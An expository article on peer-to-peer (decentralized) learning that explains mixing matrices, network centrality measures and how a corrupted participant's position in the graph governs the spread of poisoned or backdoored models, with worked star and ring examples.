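# Node centrality and the influence of corrupted participants in peer-to-peer learning

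## Learning without a server, and how position in a graph is measured

Peer-to-peer learning lets many devices or organisations train machine-learning models together without pooling their data or using a central server. Each participant trains a model on its own data, sends that model to a few others, and averages the models it receives with its own. The participants repeat this, typically for some tens of rounds. Papers also call this decentralized learning, decentralized federated learning or gossip learning. *Topology-Aware Knowledge Propagation in Decentralized Learning* (Sakarvadia, Hudson and colleagues, 2025) gives sensor networks, smart grids and smart transport as typical settings. These generate data in many places, and moving it all to one place is costly and raises privacy concerns.

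In the communication graph, each participant is a node, and an edge joins two participants that exchange models, which makes them neighbours. *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning* (Syros, Yar and colleagues, 2023) calls this graph the "learning topology" to distinguish it from the network that routes the data packets. Packets sent between neighbours in the learning topology may still pass through several relays.

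A participant that holds bad data, or wants to do damage, sends its model only to its neighbours. The damage reaches everyone else through models that honest participants have already mixed with others. The bad participant's position in the graph could therefore matter a good deal. But in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026) found that most of the earlier tests of attacks and defences they reviewed had placed bad participants at random or ad hoc.

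### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Participant $i$ starts round $t$ with parameters $\theta_i^t$. *DICE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method for tracing how one participant's data affect the others, has a useful notation that splits the round at its midpoint.

1. Local training. Participant $i$ draws a sample of its own data and changes its parameters a little in the direction that reduces its error: $\theta_i^{t+1/2} = \theta_i^t - \eta \nabla L_i(\theta_i^t)$. Here $L_i$ is the error on that sample, $\nabla L_i$ its gradient and $\eta$ the step size.
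2. Exchange. Participant $i$ sends $\theta_i^{t+1/2}$ to its neighbours and receives theirs.
3. Averaging. Participant $i$ replaces its model by a weighted average of its own and the ones it received: $\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\theta_j^{t+1/2}$.

Step 1 often takes more than one gradient step. Sakarvadia and colleagues have each device make five passes over its data per round, while Gabrielli and Tolomei use one pass.

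The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share that participant $i$ gives to the model of participant $j$. It is zero unless the two are neighbours or the same participant, and the weights that any one participant hands out add up to one. Collect them in a table and the result is the mixing matrix $W$. Stack the models of all participants as the rows of a matrix $\Theta$, and their gradients as the rows of $G$, and the whole round fits on one line:

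$$\Theta^{t+1} = W\,(\Theta^t - \eta\, G^t)$$

Row $i$ of $W$ shows how much participant $i$ takes from each model, and column $j$ shows how much each participant, including $j$ itself, takes from participant $j$'s model. The columns are more relevant to a study of corruption.

Repeated rounds multiply the matrix by itself. Suppose A and C are both neighbours of B but not of each other. C takes nothing from A in the first round, but in the second it takes B's model, which now contains some of A's, so A's first-round contribution reaches C with weight $w_{CB}\,w_{BA}$. In general, the entry of $W^t$ in row $i$ and column $k$ is the total weight that flows from $k$ to $i$ along all routes of exactly $t$ averaging steps.

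There are many variants. *Unveiling the Power of Multiple Gossip Steps* (2025) analyses a version in which participants average $Q$ times between bouts of training, which replaces $W$ with $W^Q$. In *Averaging Rate Scheduler for Decentralized Learning on Heterogeneous Data* (2024), participants move only a fraction $\gamma$ of the way towards the average, which replaces $W$ with $(1-\gamma)I + \gamma W$, where $I$ is the matrix that leaves every model unchanged. The framework of *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (2020) lets $W$ change from round to round. In some gossip learning, participants don't wait for a common round. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning* (2024), Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues describe the early form, in which each participant sends its model to one neighbour every so often, and the neighbour merges it on arrival.

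### What changes when there is a server

In ordinary federated learning, the clients train locally, a server averages all their models, and every client starts the next round from that average. Zhu and colleagues point out that this is the same algorithm as peer-to-peer learning with a mixing matrix in which every entry equals $1/n$ for $n$ participants.

Under that matrix, a client's position makes no difference, because all rows are alike, all columns are alike, and every client is one step from every other. Gabrielli and Tolomei point out that if the server fails to filter a bad update, it reaches everyone in a single round, whichever client it came from. A bad participant's position matters only when the weights are not uniform.

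Drawings of federated learning show a star with the server in the middle. In the star graph that appears below, the hub is instead an ordinary participant with its own data, and each leaf does its own averaging.

### Two ways to set the weights

The simplest rule gives equal weight to one's own model and to each neighbour's. A participant with $d_i$ neighbours then averages $1 + d_i$ models:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+d_i} \quad \text{if } j \text{ is } i \text{ itself or a neighbour of } i$$

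This is uniform neighbour averaging, which Sakarvadia and colleagues call "Unweighted". It is older than the field. *Distributed Average Consensus with Time-Varying Metropolis Weights* (Xiao, Boyd and Lall, 2006) calls it the nearest neighbor rule and credits it to a 1995 physics paper on self-driven particles.

Their own proposal, the Metropolis weights, looks at both ends of an edge:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\max(d_i, d_j)} \quad \text{for neighbours}, \qquad w_{ii} = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}$$

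The weight of each edge depends on how many neighbours its better-connected participant has, and each participant gives the remaining weight to its own model. Xiao and colleagues adapted the formula from the Metropolis algorithm, a method for drawing random samples in statistics. The formula is easy to use without a coordinator, since participants only have to tell their neighbours how many neighbours they have.

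In a star of five participants, one hub is connected to four leaves. Under uniform neighbour averaging, the hub gives 1/5 to each of the five models, and each leaf gives 1/2 to itself and 1/2 to the hub. The hub's column therefore adds up to 1/5 + 4 × 1/2 = 2.2, and each leaf's column to 1/5 + 1/2 = 0.7. Under Metropolis weights, every edge gets 1/5, so each leaf keeps 4/5 for itself and gives the hub only 1/5. Every column then adds up to one, as every row does. Such a matrix is called doubly stochastic, and each participant gives out as much weight as it takes in.

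Much of the theory assumes this property. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* includes it in its definition of a mixing matrix, whereas Zhu and colleagues require only that the rows add up to one. The difference matters because the averaging rule changes how much influence each participant has in the long run. When all participants have the same number of neighbours, though, the two rules are the same.

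### Kinds of corruption, and how to measure the harm

Corruption can enter through a participant's data or through the model it sends. The simplest case is mislabelled data, such as pictures of a seven labelled "one". An attacker may have swapped the labels, or an annotator may have been careless. In both cases, the participant can follow the protocol exactly and still send a model that has learned something false.

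Backdoor data are a more deliberate kind of corrupted data. The attacker adds a small mark, the trigger, to some training examples and gives them all the same wrong label. In the experiments of Pham and colleagues, corrupted participants put a nine-pixel pattern on 20% of their images of handwritten digits and relabelled those images as 0. The attacker wants a model that classifies ordinary digits correctly but any marked digit as 0.

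Both of these are data poisoning. In model poisoning, the participant alters the model itself before sending it. Syros and colleagues combine the two by having attackers train on backdoored data and then magnify the resulting update, so that more of it survives the averaging. Gabrielli and Tolomei separate placement from the choice of attack by writing whatever a corrupted participant sends as $\theta_i + \alpha u$, the honest model plus a push of strength $\alpha$ in direction $u$. They argue that any poisoning attack can be written this way, and that what then matters is how the push spreads. Researchers call a participant that may send anything "Byzantine", a term from the older literature on unreliable computers.

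Attackers also have different goals. Some want to make the models worse in general, while others want wrong answers on particular inputs and good performance everywhere else. Syros and colleagues focus on the second goal because a general loss of accuracy is easy to notice. There are therefore two usual measures of an attack's success, one for each goal.

The accuracy drop compares two training runs that differ only in whether the attack takes place. If $A_i$ is the test accuracy of participant $i$ in the clean run, $\tilde A_i$ its accuracy under attack and $H$ the set of honest participants, the drop is

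$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} (A_i - \tilde A_i)$$

The attack success rate measures how often a backdoor works. It is the share of test images with the trigger added that an honest participant's model assigns to the attacker's chosen label, averaged over all honest participants. The measure excludes images that truly belong to that label, because classifying them correctly would otherwise count as a success for the attacker.

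Syros and colleagues describe averaging over all participants, which would let the attackers' own models raise the attack's success rate, though only slightly when attackers make up 5% of the network. An untouched model will also misread a few marked digits as zero, so a low success rate is hard to interpret without a clean run for comparison. Averages also don't show how the effects are distributed among participants. A ten-point drop in average accuracy could mean that everyone lost ten points, or that half lost twenty and the rest lost none, and this difference matters when studying the effect of position.

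### Five measures of centrality

Sociologists studied centrality in networks long before anyone trained models over them. In *Centrality in Social Networks*, Freeman (1978) traces the idea to Alex Bavelas, whose MIT laboratory ran experiments in the late 1940s on how small groups communicate and solve problems. By the 1970s there were many measures of centrality, and Freeman considered many of them impossible to interpret. He reduced them to three ideas: degree, closeness and betweenness. Eigenvector centrality, which predates Freeman's essay, and PageRank, which followed it by two decades, are based on matrix algebra.

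For all five, let $a_{ij}$ be 1 if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, and let $n$ be the number of nodes.

The degree of node $i$ is its number of neighbours, $d_i = \sum_j a_{ij}$. Freeman interprets degree as a measure of activity, since a node of high degree is in direct contact with many others.

Closeness is one divided by the average distance to all other nodes, where distance means the number of edges on a shortest path:

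$$C_i = \frac{n-1}{\sum_{j \neq i} \mathrm{dist}(i,j)}$$

Closeness centrality equals 1 for a node that has every other node as a neighbour, and it only makes sense if the graph is connected. Bavelas thought that a message starting from the most central position would spread through the whole network in the least time, so closeness looks like a natural candidate for predicting the spread of a bad model. Its definition varies between papers. Boldi and Vigna (2013), in *Axioms for Centrality*, leave out the factor $n-1$ and also propose a related measure, harmonic centrality, which adds up the reciprocals of the distances.

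Betweenness counts how often a node lies on the shortest paths between others. If $\sigma_{jk}$ is the number of shortest paths between $j$ and $k$, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ the number of those that pass through $i$, then

$$B_i = \sum_{j<k;\; j,k \neq i} \frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

Freeman ties this to control, because a person who relays messages between others can withhold or distort them. The idea fits peer-to-peer learning only loosely, because models spread over every edge at once in each round, not just along shortest paths.

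Eigenvector centrality starts from a complaint about degree, which treats all neighbours as equal. Hanneman and Riddle, in *Centrality and power*, explain it with two people who have five friends each. One has friends who know hardly anybody else, and the other has friends who are themselves well connected. The second seems more central. To capture this, let each node's score be proportional to the sum of its neighbours' scores:

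$$x_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_j$$

Here $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of the $a_{ij}$, meaning the largest number for which the equations have a solution other than all zeros. Only the ratios between scores are meaningful.

Hanneman and Riddle also describe the sociologist Phillip Bonacich's idea that ties to poorly connected people may bring more power, because those people depend on you. Uniform neighbour averaging has a somewhat similar effect, since a participant with one neighbour gives that neighbour half the weight in its average, while a participant with nine neighbours gives each of them a tenth.

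PageRank began as a way to rank web pages. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) compares it to an idealised surfer who moves about the web at random. With probability $\alpha$ the surfer follows a random link from the current page, and otherwise jumps to a page anywhere. A node's score is the share of time the surfer spends there:

$$p_i = \frac{1-\alpha}{n} + \alpha \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{d_j}\,p_j$$

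Each node divides its score equally among its neighbours, so on a graph whose edges run both ways, PageRank is closely related to degree. Boldi and Vigna explain that as $\alpha$ goes to 1, the scores become proportional to the number of neighbours.

Anyone who has the list of edges can compute all five without knowing the mixing matrix, the number of rounds or the data.

### A star and a ring

Freeman works through the five-node star, the standard test case. The hub has four neighbours, each one step away, so its closeness is 4/4 = 1. A leaf has one neighbour. It is one step from the hub and two from each of the other three leaves, a total of seven steps, so its closeness is 4/7. The four leaves form six pairs, and the only shortest path between each pair runs through the hub, so the hub's betweenness is 6 and a leaf's is 0.

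The eigenvector scores, $h$ for the hub and $l$ for a leaf, satisfy $\lambda h = 4l$ and $\lambda l = h$, which give $\lambda = 2$ and $h = 2l$. *A Generic Axiomatic Characterization of Centrality Measures in Social Network* (Bandyopadhyay, Murty and Narayanam, 2017) lists these scores as $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $1/(2\sqrt{2})$. It lists closeness as 4 for the hub and 5/2 for a leaf because it sums reciprocal distances, so it is worth checking which formula a paper uses before comparing numbers.

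In a ring of six participants, each has two neighbours one step away, two participants two steps away and one, directly opposite, three steps away. Rotating the ring can move any participant to any other's position, so every measure that depends on the graph alone gives all six the same value.

| | Star: hub | Star: leaf | Six-node ring: any node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Closeness | 1 | 4/7 | 5/9 |
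| Betweenness | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Eigenvector entry (ratio within the graph) | 2 | 1 | all equal |
| PageRank, with $\alpha$ = 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 1/6 |

Both averaging rules assign each node on the ring a weight of 1/3 for itself and 1/3 for each neighbour, but their weights differ on the star, as the column sums showed.

Freeman calculated degree, betweenness and closeness for all 34 possible graphs of five points. The measures of overall centralisation agree that the star is the most centralised and that the circle and the complete graph are the least, but they disagree about the graphs in between. The measures also differ in a slightly larger graph, where two fully connected groups of four are linked only by a ninth participant with one neighbour in each group. The ninth participant has the lowest degree (2) and the lowest eigenvector score in the graph, but the highest betweenness (16)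 and the highest closeness (8/14). An attacker choosing by betweenness would therefore target it first, even though it would be the last choice by degree.

### The graphs used in experiments

Researchers run these experiments on a few standard families of graphs, which differ mainly in whether some participants are more central than others, and in what way.

In an Erdős–Rényi random graph, each pair of participants is joined with the same probability, independently of all other pairs. Degrees vary by chance but stay near the average. In the Watts–Strogatz model, a small-world graph starts as a ring in which each node also has edges to its next few neighbours. One end of some edges is then moved to a randomly chosen node. The graph keeps much of the ring's local clustering, and the rewired edges act as shortcuts that reduce the distances between nodes. Most degrees are again similar.

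In a scale-free graph, a few nodes are hubs with very many neighbours, while most nodes have few. The Barabási–Albert construction produces such a graph by adding nodes one at a time and connecting each preferentially to nodes that already have many edges, so a few early nodes become the hubs. Syros and colleagues give the internet as an example of a scale-free graph.

Geometric graphs place participants at random points in a square and connect any two within a certain distance, like radios with limited range. With no long-range edges, a message must cross the square in short hops. Gabrielli and Tolomei use 50 participants and a range of 0.17 in a square of side 1.

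Their ring of cliques has ten groups of five participants. Each participant is connected to everyone else in its group, and a single edge links each group to the next around a circle. Participants have nearly equal degrees but differ in whether they hold one of the linking edges. Their core-periphery graph has 10 core and 40 peripheral participants. Two core members are neighbours with probability 0.6, a core and a peripheral member with probability 0.15, and two peripheral members with probability 0.03. On average, a core member has about eleven neighbours and a peripheral member has fewer than three.

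Some experiments also use block models, which are random graphs with communities. Sakarvadia and colleagues divide 33 devices into three communities, connect two devices in the same community with probability 0.5, and vary the probability of a connection between communities from 0.009 to 0.9. At the top of that range, there are more edges between communities than within them, so the groups are no longer communities in the usual sense.

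Comparisons between graph families are more reliable when the graphs have similar density. Syros and colleagues test three families with 60 participants each. Participants average 5.5 neighbours in the random graph, 12 in the small-world graph and 19.2 in the scale-free graph, so any difference between the families could come from the shape of the graph or from the number of edges. Gabrielli and Tolomei set their parameters so that every family averages roughly four to five neighbours, which makes it easier to attribute differences between their graphs to shape.

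## How the averaging rule sets a participant's long-run weight

To see how a participant's position in the graph affects its influence over many rounds, it helps to first ignore training and consider only averaging. Each participant starts with some model, and every round multiplies the stack of models by $W$. Economists call this the DeGroot model, after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who in 1974 described people forming an opinion by repeatedly averaging the opinions of those around them. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study when such people reach the right answer. Their mathematics applies to each model parameter separately.

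### Why repeated averaging settles on a weighted mean

For any single parameter, an average is never above the highest value that goes into it or below the lowest, so the gap between the participants' highest and lowest values can't grow. If the graph is connected and everyone also gives some weight to their own model, then after a few rounds every participant's value includes a little of everyone else's. This lowers the highest value and raises the lowest. The gap shrinks by at least a fixed fraction each time this many rounds pass, so it goes to zero.

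If two participants each adopt the other's value, they will swap values forever. Uniform neighbour averaging and Metropolis weights both avoid this because every participant keeps some weight on their own model.

The value on which everybody settles is a weighted mean of the starting values, $\sum_i \pi_i \theta_i^0$, where the weights $\pi_i$ add up to one. Golub and Jackson find the weights with a short argument. Suppose the clock starts one round later, when the models are already $W\Theta^0$. The final value must be the same, because it is the same process. So $\pi^\top \Theta^0 = \pi^\top W \Theta^0$ for every possible set of starting models, which is only possible if

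$$\pi^\top = \pi^\top W, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \pi_k = \sum_i \pi_i\, w_{ik}$$

This makes $\pi$ the left eigenvector of $W$ with eigenvalue 1, also called the Perron vector. Its entry $\pi_k$ is the long-run weight of participant $k$. The second form of the equation shows that a participant has a large long-run weight if participants with large long-run weights give it a lot of weight.

An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the DeGroot model uses the term "eigenvector centrality" for the eigenvector of the weight matrix. The eigenvector centrality in the previous section is computed from the list of edges alone, so the two generally differ.

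### Degree plus one, or an equal share

For uniform neighbour averaging on an undirected graph, the solution is

$$\pi_k = \frac{1+d_k}{\sum_j (1+d_j)}$$

To check this formula, let $S$ be the sum in the denominator. A neighbour $i$ has long-run weight $(1+d_i)/S$ and gives participant $k$ the fraction $1/(1+d_i)$ of its average, so it contributes $1/S$, whatever its degree. Participant $k$ gets $1/S$ from each of its $d_k$ neighbours and another $1/S$ from itself, which adds up to its long-run weight, $(1+d_k)/S$. Golub and Jackson state the result without the "plus one", for people who listen only to their neighbours, and credit it to the economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel.

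When the matrix is doubly stochastic, every participant has long-run weight $1/n$, whatever the graph looks like. Setting every $\pi_i$ to $1/n$ satisfies the eigenvector equation because the right-hand side is then $1/n$ times a column sum, and every column sum is one.

The table applies both results to the five-node star and to the earlier nine-node graph, in which one participant links two fully connected groups of four.

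| Participant | Degree | Long-run weight, uniform averaging | Long-run weight, Metropolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star: hub | 4 | 5/13 (38%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| Star: leaf | 1 | 2/13 (15%) | 1/5 (20%) |
| Two groups: the link | 2 | 3/37 (8%) | 1/9 (11%) |
| Two groups: member next to the link | 4 | 5/37 (14%) | 1/9 (11%) |
| Two groups: any other member | 3 | 4/37 (11%) | 1/9 (11%) |

Under uniform averaging, the hub of the star has two and a half times the long-run weight of a leaf, while under Metropolis weights it has the same weight as a leaf. The participant linking the two groups has the highest betweenness and closeness in its graph, yet uniform averaging gives it the lowest long-run weight of the nine participants. Of the five centrality scores, only degree affects long-run weight under uniform averaging, and none does under Metropolis weights.

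Giving all participants equal long-run weight shifts influence from the core to the periphery, which gains as much in total as the core loses. In the core-periphery graph of Gabrielli and Tolomei, uniform averaging gives a typical core member around 4.6% of the total weight and a typical peripheral member around 1.4%, while a doubly stochastic rule gives each 2%. Switching from uniform averaging to Metropolis weights, which are doubly stochastic, therefore makes a corrupted core member less harmful and a corrupted peripheral member more harmful.

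A participant's long-run weight also depends on the size of the network. Golub and Jackson prove that when everyone starts with an independent, noisy estimate of the truth, a growing crowd converges on the truth only if the largest long-run weight shrinks to zero. In a star of $n$ participants under uniform averaging, the hub's weight is $n/(3n-2)$, which stays above a third however many leaves there are, so the hub's error never averages out. On a ring, everyone's weight is $1/n$, so one bad participant in a thousand has little influence.

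### What happens if the hub bends the rule

Another of Golub and Jackson's examples shows where the hub's weight comes from. Let each leaf of a star give the hub a weight $a$, and let the hub give all the leaves together a weight $b$. The hub's long-run weight is then

$$\pi_{\text{hub}} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

With $a = 1/2$ and $b = 4/5$, this gives 5/13, the hub's weight under uniform averaging. With $a = 1/5$ and $b = 4/5$, it gives 1/5, the weight under Metropolis weights. The hub's long-run weight depends only on the ratio of the attention it receives to the attention it gives, so the hub can mostly determine the outcome even when the leaves give it little attention, provided it gives them even less.

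A weakness of the doubly stochastic rules is that they give equal long-run weights only if everyone applies them, and nobody can see how a neighbour computes its average. If the leaves follow the Metropolis formula but the hub gives its own model 99% of the weight in its average instead of 20%, then $b$, the total weight the hub gives the leaves' models, falls from 0.8 to 0.01. The hub's long-run weight rises from 20% to 95%.

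A participant can also have a large long-run weight when few others listen to it directly. In another example from Golub and Jackson, the participants form a line, and each gives most of its weight to the neighbour on its left and little to the one on its right. If the split is 90 to 10, the participant at the left end of a long line has a long-run weight of about 89%, although only one other participant listens to it directly. Neither of the two standard rules produces such lopsided weights, but participants could produce them by choosing weights based on trust or data quality.

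### From averaging to training

Now let the participants train as well, so that each round is $\Theta^{t+1} = W(\Theta^t - \eta\, G^t)$. Multiply both sides by $\pi^\top$ and use $\pi^\top W = \pi^\top$. The weighted mean of all models, $\bar\theta^t = \sum_i \pi_i \theta_i^t$, then follows

$$\bar\theta^{t+1} = \bar\theta^t - \eta \sum_i \pi_i \nabla L_i(\theta_i^t)$$

As long as the participants' models stay close together, training is ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss $\sum_i \pi_i L_i$, where the long-run weight $\pi_i$ determines how much participant $i$'s data count.

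Chen and Sayed (2013), in *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks*, prove this for a broad family of such algorithms with noisy gradients and a small constant step size. (They use the transposed matrix, so their Perron vector is a right eigenvector.) All participants end up near the minimum of the weighted loss, at a mean squared distance at most proportional to the step size. The proof requires the weighted loss to be strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped), though individual losses need not be. Neural networks don't meet that condition, so for them the result is only a guide.

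In a simple case, the long-run weights directly determine the harm. Suppose the model is a single number and each participant's loss is half the squared distance from the value that best fits its data. That value is 0 for honest participants and 1 for the corrupted one. The weighted loss is then lowest when the model equals the corrupted participant's long-run weight. In the five-node star under uniform averaging, the models settle near 0.38 if the hub is corrupted and near 0.15 if a leaf is. Under Metropolis weights, they settle near 0.2 in both cases. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the error of doubly stochastic averaging with mislabelled data that does not depend on the graph.

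In Chen and Sayed's result, the weight on a participant's loss also depends on its step size, which multiplies its entry in the Perron vector. Under uniform averaging, a leaf of the star that takes steps two and a half times as large as everyone else's therefore has the same weight as the hub. Magnifying an update before sending it, as the attackers in Syros and colleagues' work do, should have much the same effect. In Part II of *On the Learning Behavior of Adaptive Networks* (2013), Chen and Sayed also show that a designer who knows the graph can choose the entries of the matrix to give each participant's data a desired weight.

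A corrupted participant with a small long-run weight can still do much harm by using extreme data. *Distributed Optimization Under Adversarial Nodes* (Sundaram and Gharesifard, 2016) proves a general version of this for any algorithm that always finds the exact minimum of the summed losses when everyone is honest. One adversary can steer such an algorithm to any value by acting as if it had a different loss function, chosen so that the total has its minimum at that value. Nobody can detect this, because an honest participant could have had that loss. The argument works from any position in the graph, but it allows the adversary nearly any convex loss function, which gives it much more freedom than putting wrong labels on real images would.

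### Position against evidence

Ntemos, Bordignon and colleagues (2021), in *Deception in Social Learning*, work out how a participant's position in the network trades off against the quality of everyone's data. Their participants each receive a new observation every round and try to decide which of two hypotheses is true, rather than train a model.

Participant $k$ holds a belief $\mu_k(h)$, the probability it assigns to hypothesis $h$. In each round it first applies Bayes' rule to its new observation $x_k$, using the probability $P_k(x_k \mid h)$ of that observation under each hypothesis. Then it combines the results from its neighbourhood in a weighted geometric mean:

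$$\psi_k(h) \propto P_k(x_k \mid h)\,\mu_k(h), \qquad \mu_k^{\text{new}}(h) \propto \prod_j \psi_j(h)^{w_{kj}}$$

Corrupted participants use false probabilities in the first step and carry out the second step honestly, which makes them hard to spot.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Let $\lambda_k$ be the logarithm of the odds that participant $k$ gives to the false hypothesis, and $e_k$ the evidence for it in the latest observation. Then $\lambda^{t+1} = W(\lambda^t + e^t)$, which has the same form as a round of training, with evidence in place of gradient steps. The long-run weights therefore come in again. Ntemos and colleagues prove that everyone ends up certain of the false hypothesis if

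$$\sum_{k \in H} \pi_k D_k \;<\; \sum_{k \in C} \pi_k F_k$$

and certain of the true one if the inequality goes the other way. Here $H$ and $C$ are the honest and the corrupted participants. $D_k$ is the average evidence for the truth in one observation of an honest participant, and $F_k$ the average evidence for the falsehood that a corrupted one feeds in. Each side multiplies long-run weight by strength of evidence, so a poorly placed group of honest participants can still win if their data are good enough.

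The outcome is all or nothing because evidence accumulates every round. In training, the opposing pulls instead balance at intermediate values, such as the 0.38 and 0.15 above.

Ntemos and colleagues simulated 15 participants, four of them corrupted, with uniform averaging. When each observation pointed to the truth with probability 0.8, the corrupted participants misled everyone, both on a random graph and on a star with a corrupted hub. At 0.9, participants reached the truth on the random graph but not on the star.

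The condition explains the split. Given these simulations' limit on false evidence, the corrupted participants need a combined long-run weight of about 21% in the first case and about 29% in the second to mislead the network. If all 15 participants had the same number of neighbours, the four corrupted ones would hold 27%, between the two thresholds. On the star, the hub alone holds 15/43, and the hub and three leaves together hold 21/43, or 49%. When Ntemos and colleagues varied the corrupted participants' combined weight directly, the switch from truth to falsehood occurred at the weight the formula predicted.

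But with a looser limit on false evidence, the threshold at 0.9 drops to about 16%, and the same random graph settled on the falsehood. False probabilities drawn at random did not mislead the network in any of the cases tested, which suggests that accidental corruption is much less dangerous here than a deliberate attack. The adversaries in this model don't know the truth either, so they cannot reliably argue against it if their own observations carry no information about it. Ntemos and colleagues prove that in this situation no choice of false probabilities will mislead the network under both hypotheses.

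### A participant that never listens

The corrupted participants discussed so far mostly average as they should, but one could instead ignore its neighbours and send the same model every round. Its row in $W$ then has a 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the star's hub does this, $b$ is zero in the formula for its long-run weight, which becomes $a/a = 1$.

The same happens at any other position, though how soon depends on the position. Honest participants keep averaging in some of the fixed model, directly or through others, while that model never changes. In a connected graph under pure averaging, everyone therefore ends up with the fixed model, whether it comes from the hub or a leaf and whether the honest participants use uniform or Metropolis weights.

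Position matters again when two such participants hold different values. If one end of a line of five always holds the value 0 and the other always holds 1, the three participants in between settle at 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 under uniform averaging, depending on how close they are to each end.

Training on their own data protects honest participants less than one might expect. Many training schedules reduce the step size over time, and Sundaram and Gharesifard prove that if it shrinks to zero, a single participant with a fixed value still draws all the others to that value, whatever their data. This happens because smaller steps weaken the pull of training but not the pull of averaging.

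In *Information Exchange and Learning Dynamics over Weakly-Connected Adaptive Networks*, Ying and Sayed (2014) analyse learning with a constant step size when some groups send models but never take in any from others. Their examples of such senders include intruders and stubborn people. The receivers end up close to a point that depends only on the senders. Their mean squared distance from that point is at most proportional to the step size, so honest data keep some influence, but only within that limit.

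The one-number example shows how much that can be. Let the corrupted participant in the five-node star always send 1, and let the honest four train towards 0 with step size $\eta$, so that a step of 0.1 takes a model a tenth of the way to 0 each round. Solving for the point at which nothing changes any more gives these averages over the honest participants:

| Step size | Metropolis, hub corrupted | Metropolis, leaf corrupted | Uniform, hub corrupted | Uniform, leaf corrupted |
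|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With tiny steps, the corrupted participant succeeds whether it is the hub or a leaf. With larger steps, a corrupted hub does about twice as much harm as a corrupted leaf, even under Metropolis weights, which make the two equally harmful when they follow the protocol. When participants make full passes over their data in each round, their models can change a lot between averaging steps, and training may stop well before the models settle.

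## How fast and how far a bad update travels

Under Metropolis weights, all participants have equal influence in the long run, but training usually stops much earlier. The main experiments of Gabrielli and Tolomei last 30 rounds. Training in *Beyond Passive Aggregation* (Pan and Tang, 2026), a study of how backdoors spread and how to detect them, stops after 15. By then, a bad update from a remote node may hardly have reached the other side of the graph.

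### Adding up the exposure

A walk is any route along the edges of a graph, including one that passes through the same participant twice. The matrix $A$ has entries $a_{ij}$, which are 1 if $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The entry of $A^t$ in row $i$ and column $k$ is the number of $t$-step walks between $k$ and $i$. *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures* (Benzi and Klymko, 2013) uses this standard fact to compare centrality scores.

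Powers of $W$ also count walks, but each walk is weighted by the product of the weights along it, and waiting at a participant for a round counts as a step. In the five-node star with Metropolis weights, the only two-step walk from one leaf to another goes through the hub and has weight 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.04. A three-step walk between the same leaves includes one wait, at the first leaf, the hub or the second leaf. These three walks have weights 0.032, 0.008 and 0.032, which add up to 0.072.

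A corrupted participant usually sends a fresh bad update every round. When training ends after $T$ rounds, the first of these has been through $T$ rounds of averaging and the last through only one. Gabrielli and Tolomei therefore add up the powers of $W$. They define the sum for any set of corrupted participants, but for a single source $k$ it is

$$E_T(k) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i \neq k} (W^t)_{ik}$$

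This is the cumulative exposure of the honest participants to $k$. Gabrielli and Tolomei also divide by the number of honest participants to get an average. Computing it takes $T$ multiplications of a vector by $W$ and no training run, but it ignores any effect of local training on the update as it spreads.

### The hub's head start

Suppose the star's hub is corrupted. With Metropolis weights, all five participants, including the hub, give the hub's model a weight of 1/5. The entries in the hub's column of the weight matrix are therefore all equal, and further averaging doesn't change them, so each leaf's exposure is 1/5 in every round. Total exposure over four leaves and $T$ rounds is $0.8T$.

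A corrupted leaf also gets 1/5 from the hub, but nothing from it reaches the other three leaves until the second round. The weight of its update in its own model is 0.8 after one round and falls towards 0.2, following $0.2 + 0.75 \times 0.8^t$. Since every column adds up to one, the other four participants together hold the rest, $0.8 - 0.75 \times 0.8^t$. Summing over $T$ rounds gives

$$E_T(\text{leaf}) = 0.8T - 3\,(1 - 0.8^T)$$

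| Rounds | Metropolis: hub | Metropolis: leaf | Ratio | Uniform: hub | Uniform: leaf | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 15.7 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 30 | 24 | 21 | 1.1 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 2.6 |

Under Metropolis weights, the hub's lead never exceeds 3, the amount the hub gains in just under four rounds, so the lead becomes proportionally smaller as training continues. Under uniform averaging, the hub's relative advantage also shrinks, but it settles at 2.5, the ratio of the long-run weights.

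For any doubly stochastic rule, the same argument about columns gives $E_T(k) = T - \sum_t (W^t)_{kk}$. A corrupted participant therefore does the least harm when most of its influence stays at its own node or soon returns there.

### What each centrality score captures

In the first round, only a corrupted participant's neighbours receive updates from it, so degree is the natural score for that round. It is imperfect because the neighbours' own degrees also affect the weights they give. Under Metropolis weights, a participant with $d$ neighbours has a first-round exposure of at most $d/(1+d)$. Going from 4 neighbours to 19 raises that limit only from 0.8 to 0.95, because the participant reaches more neighbours but each gives it less weight.

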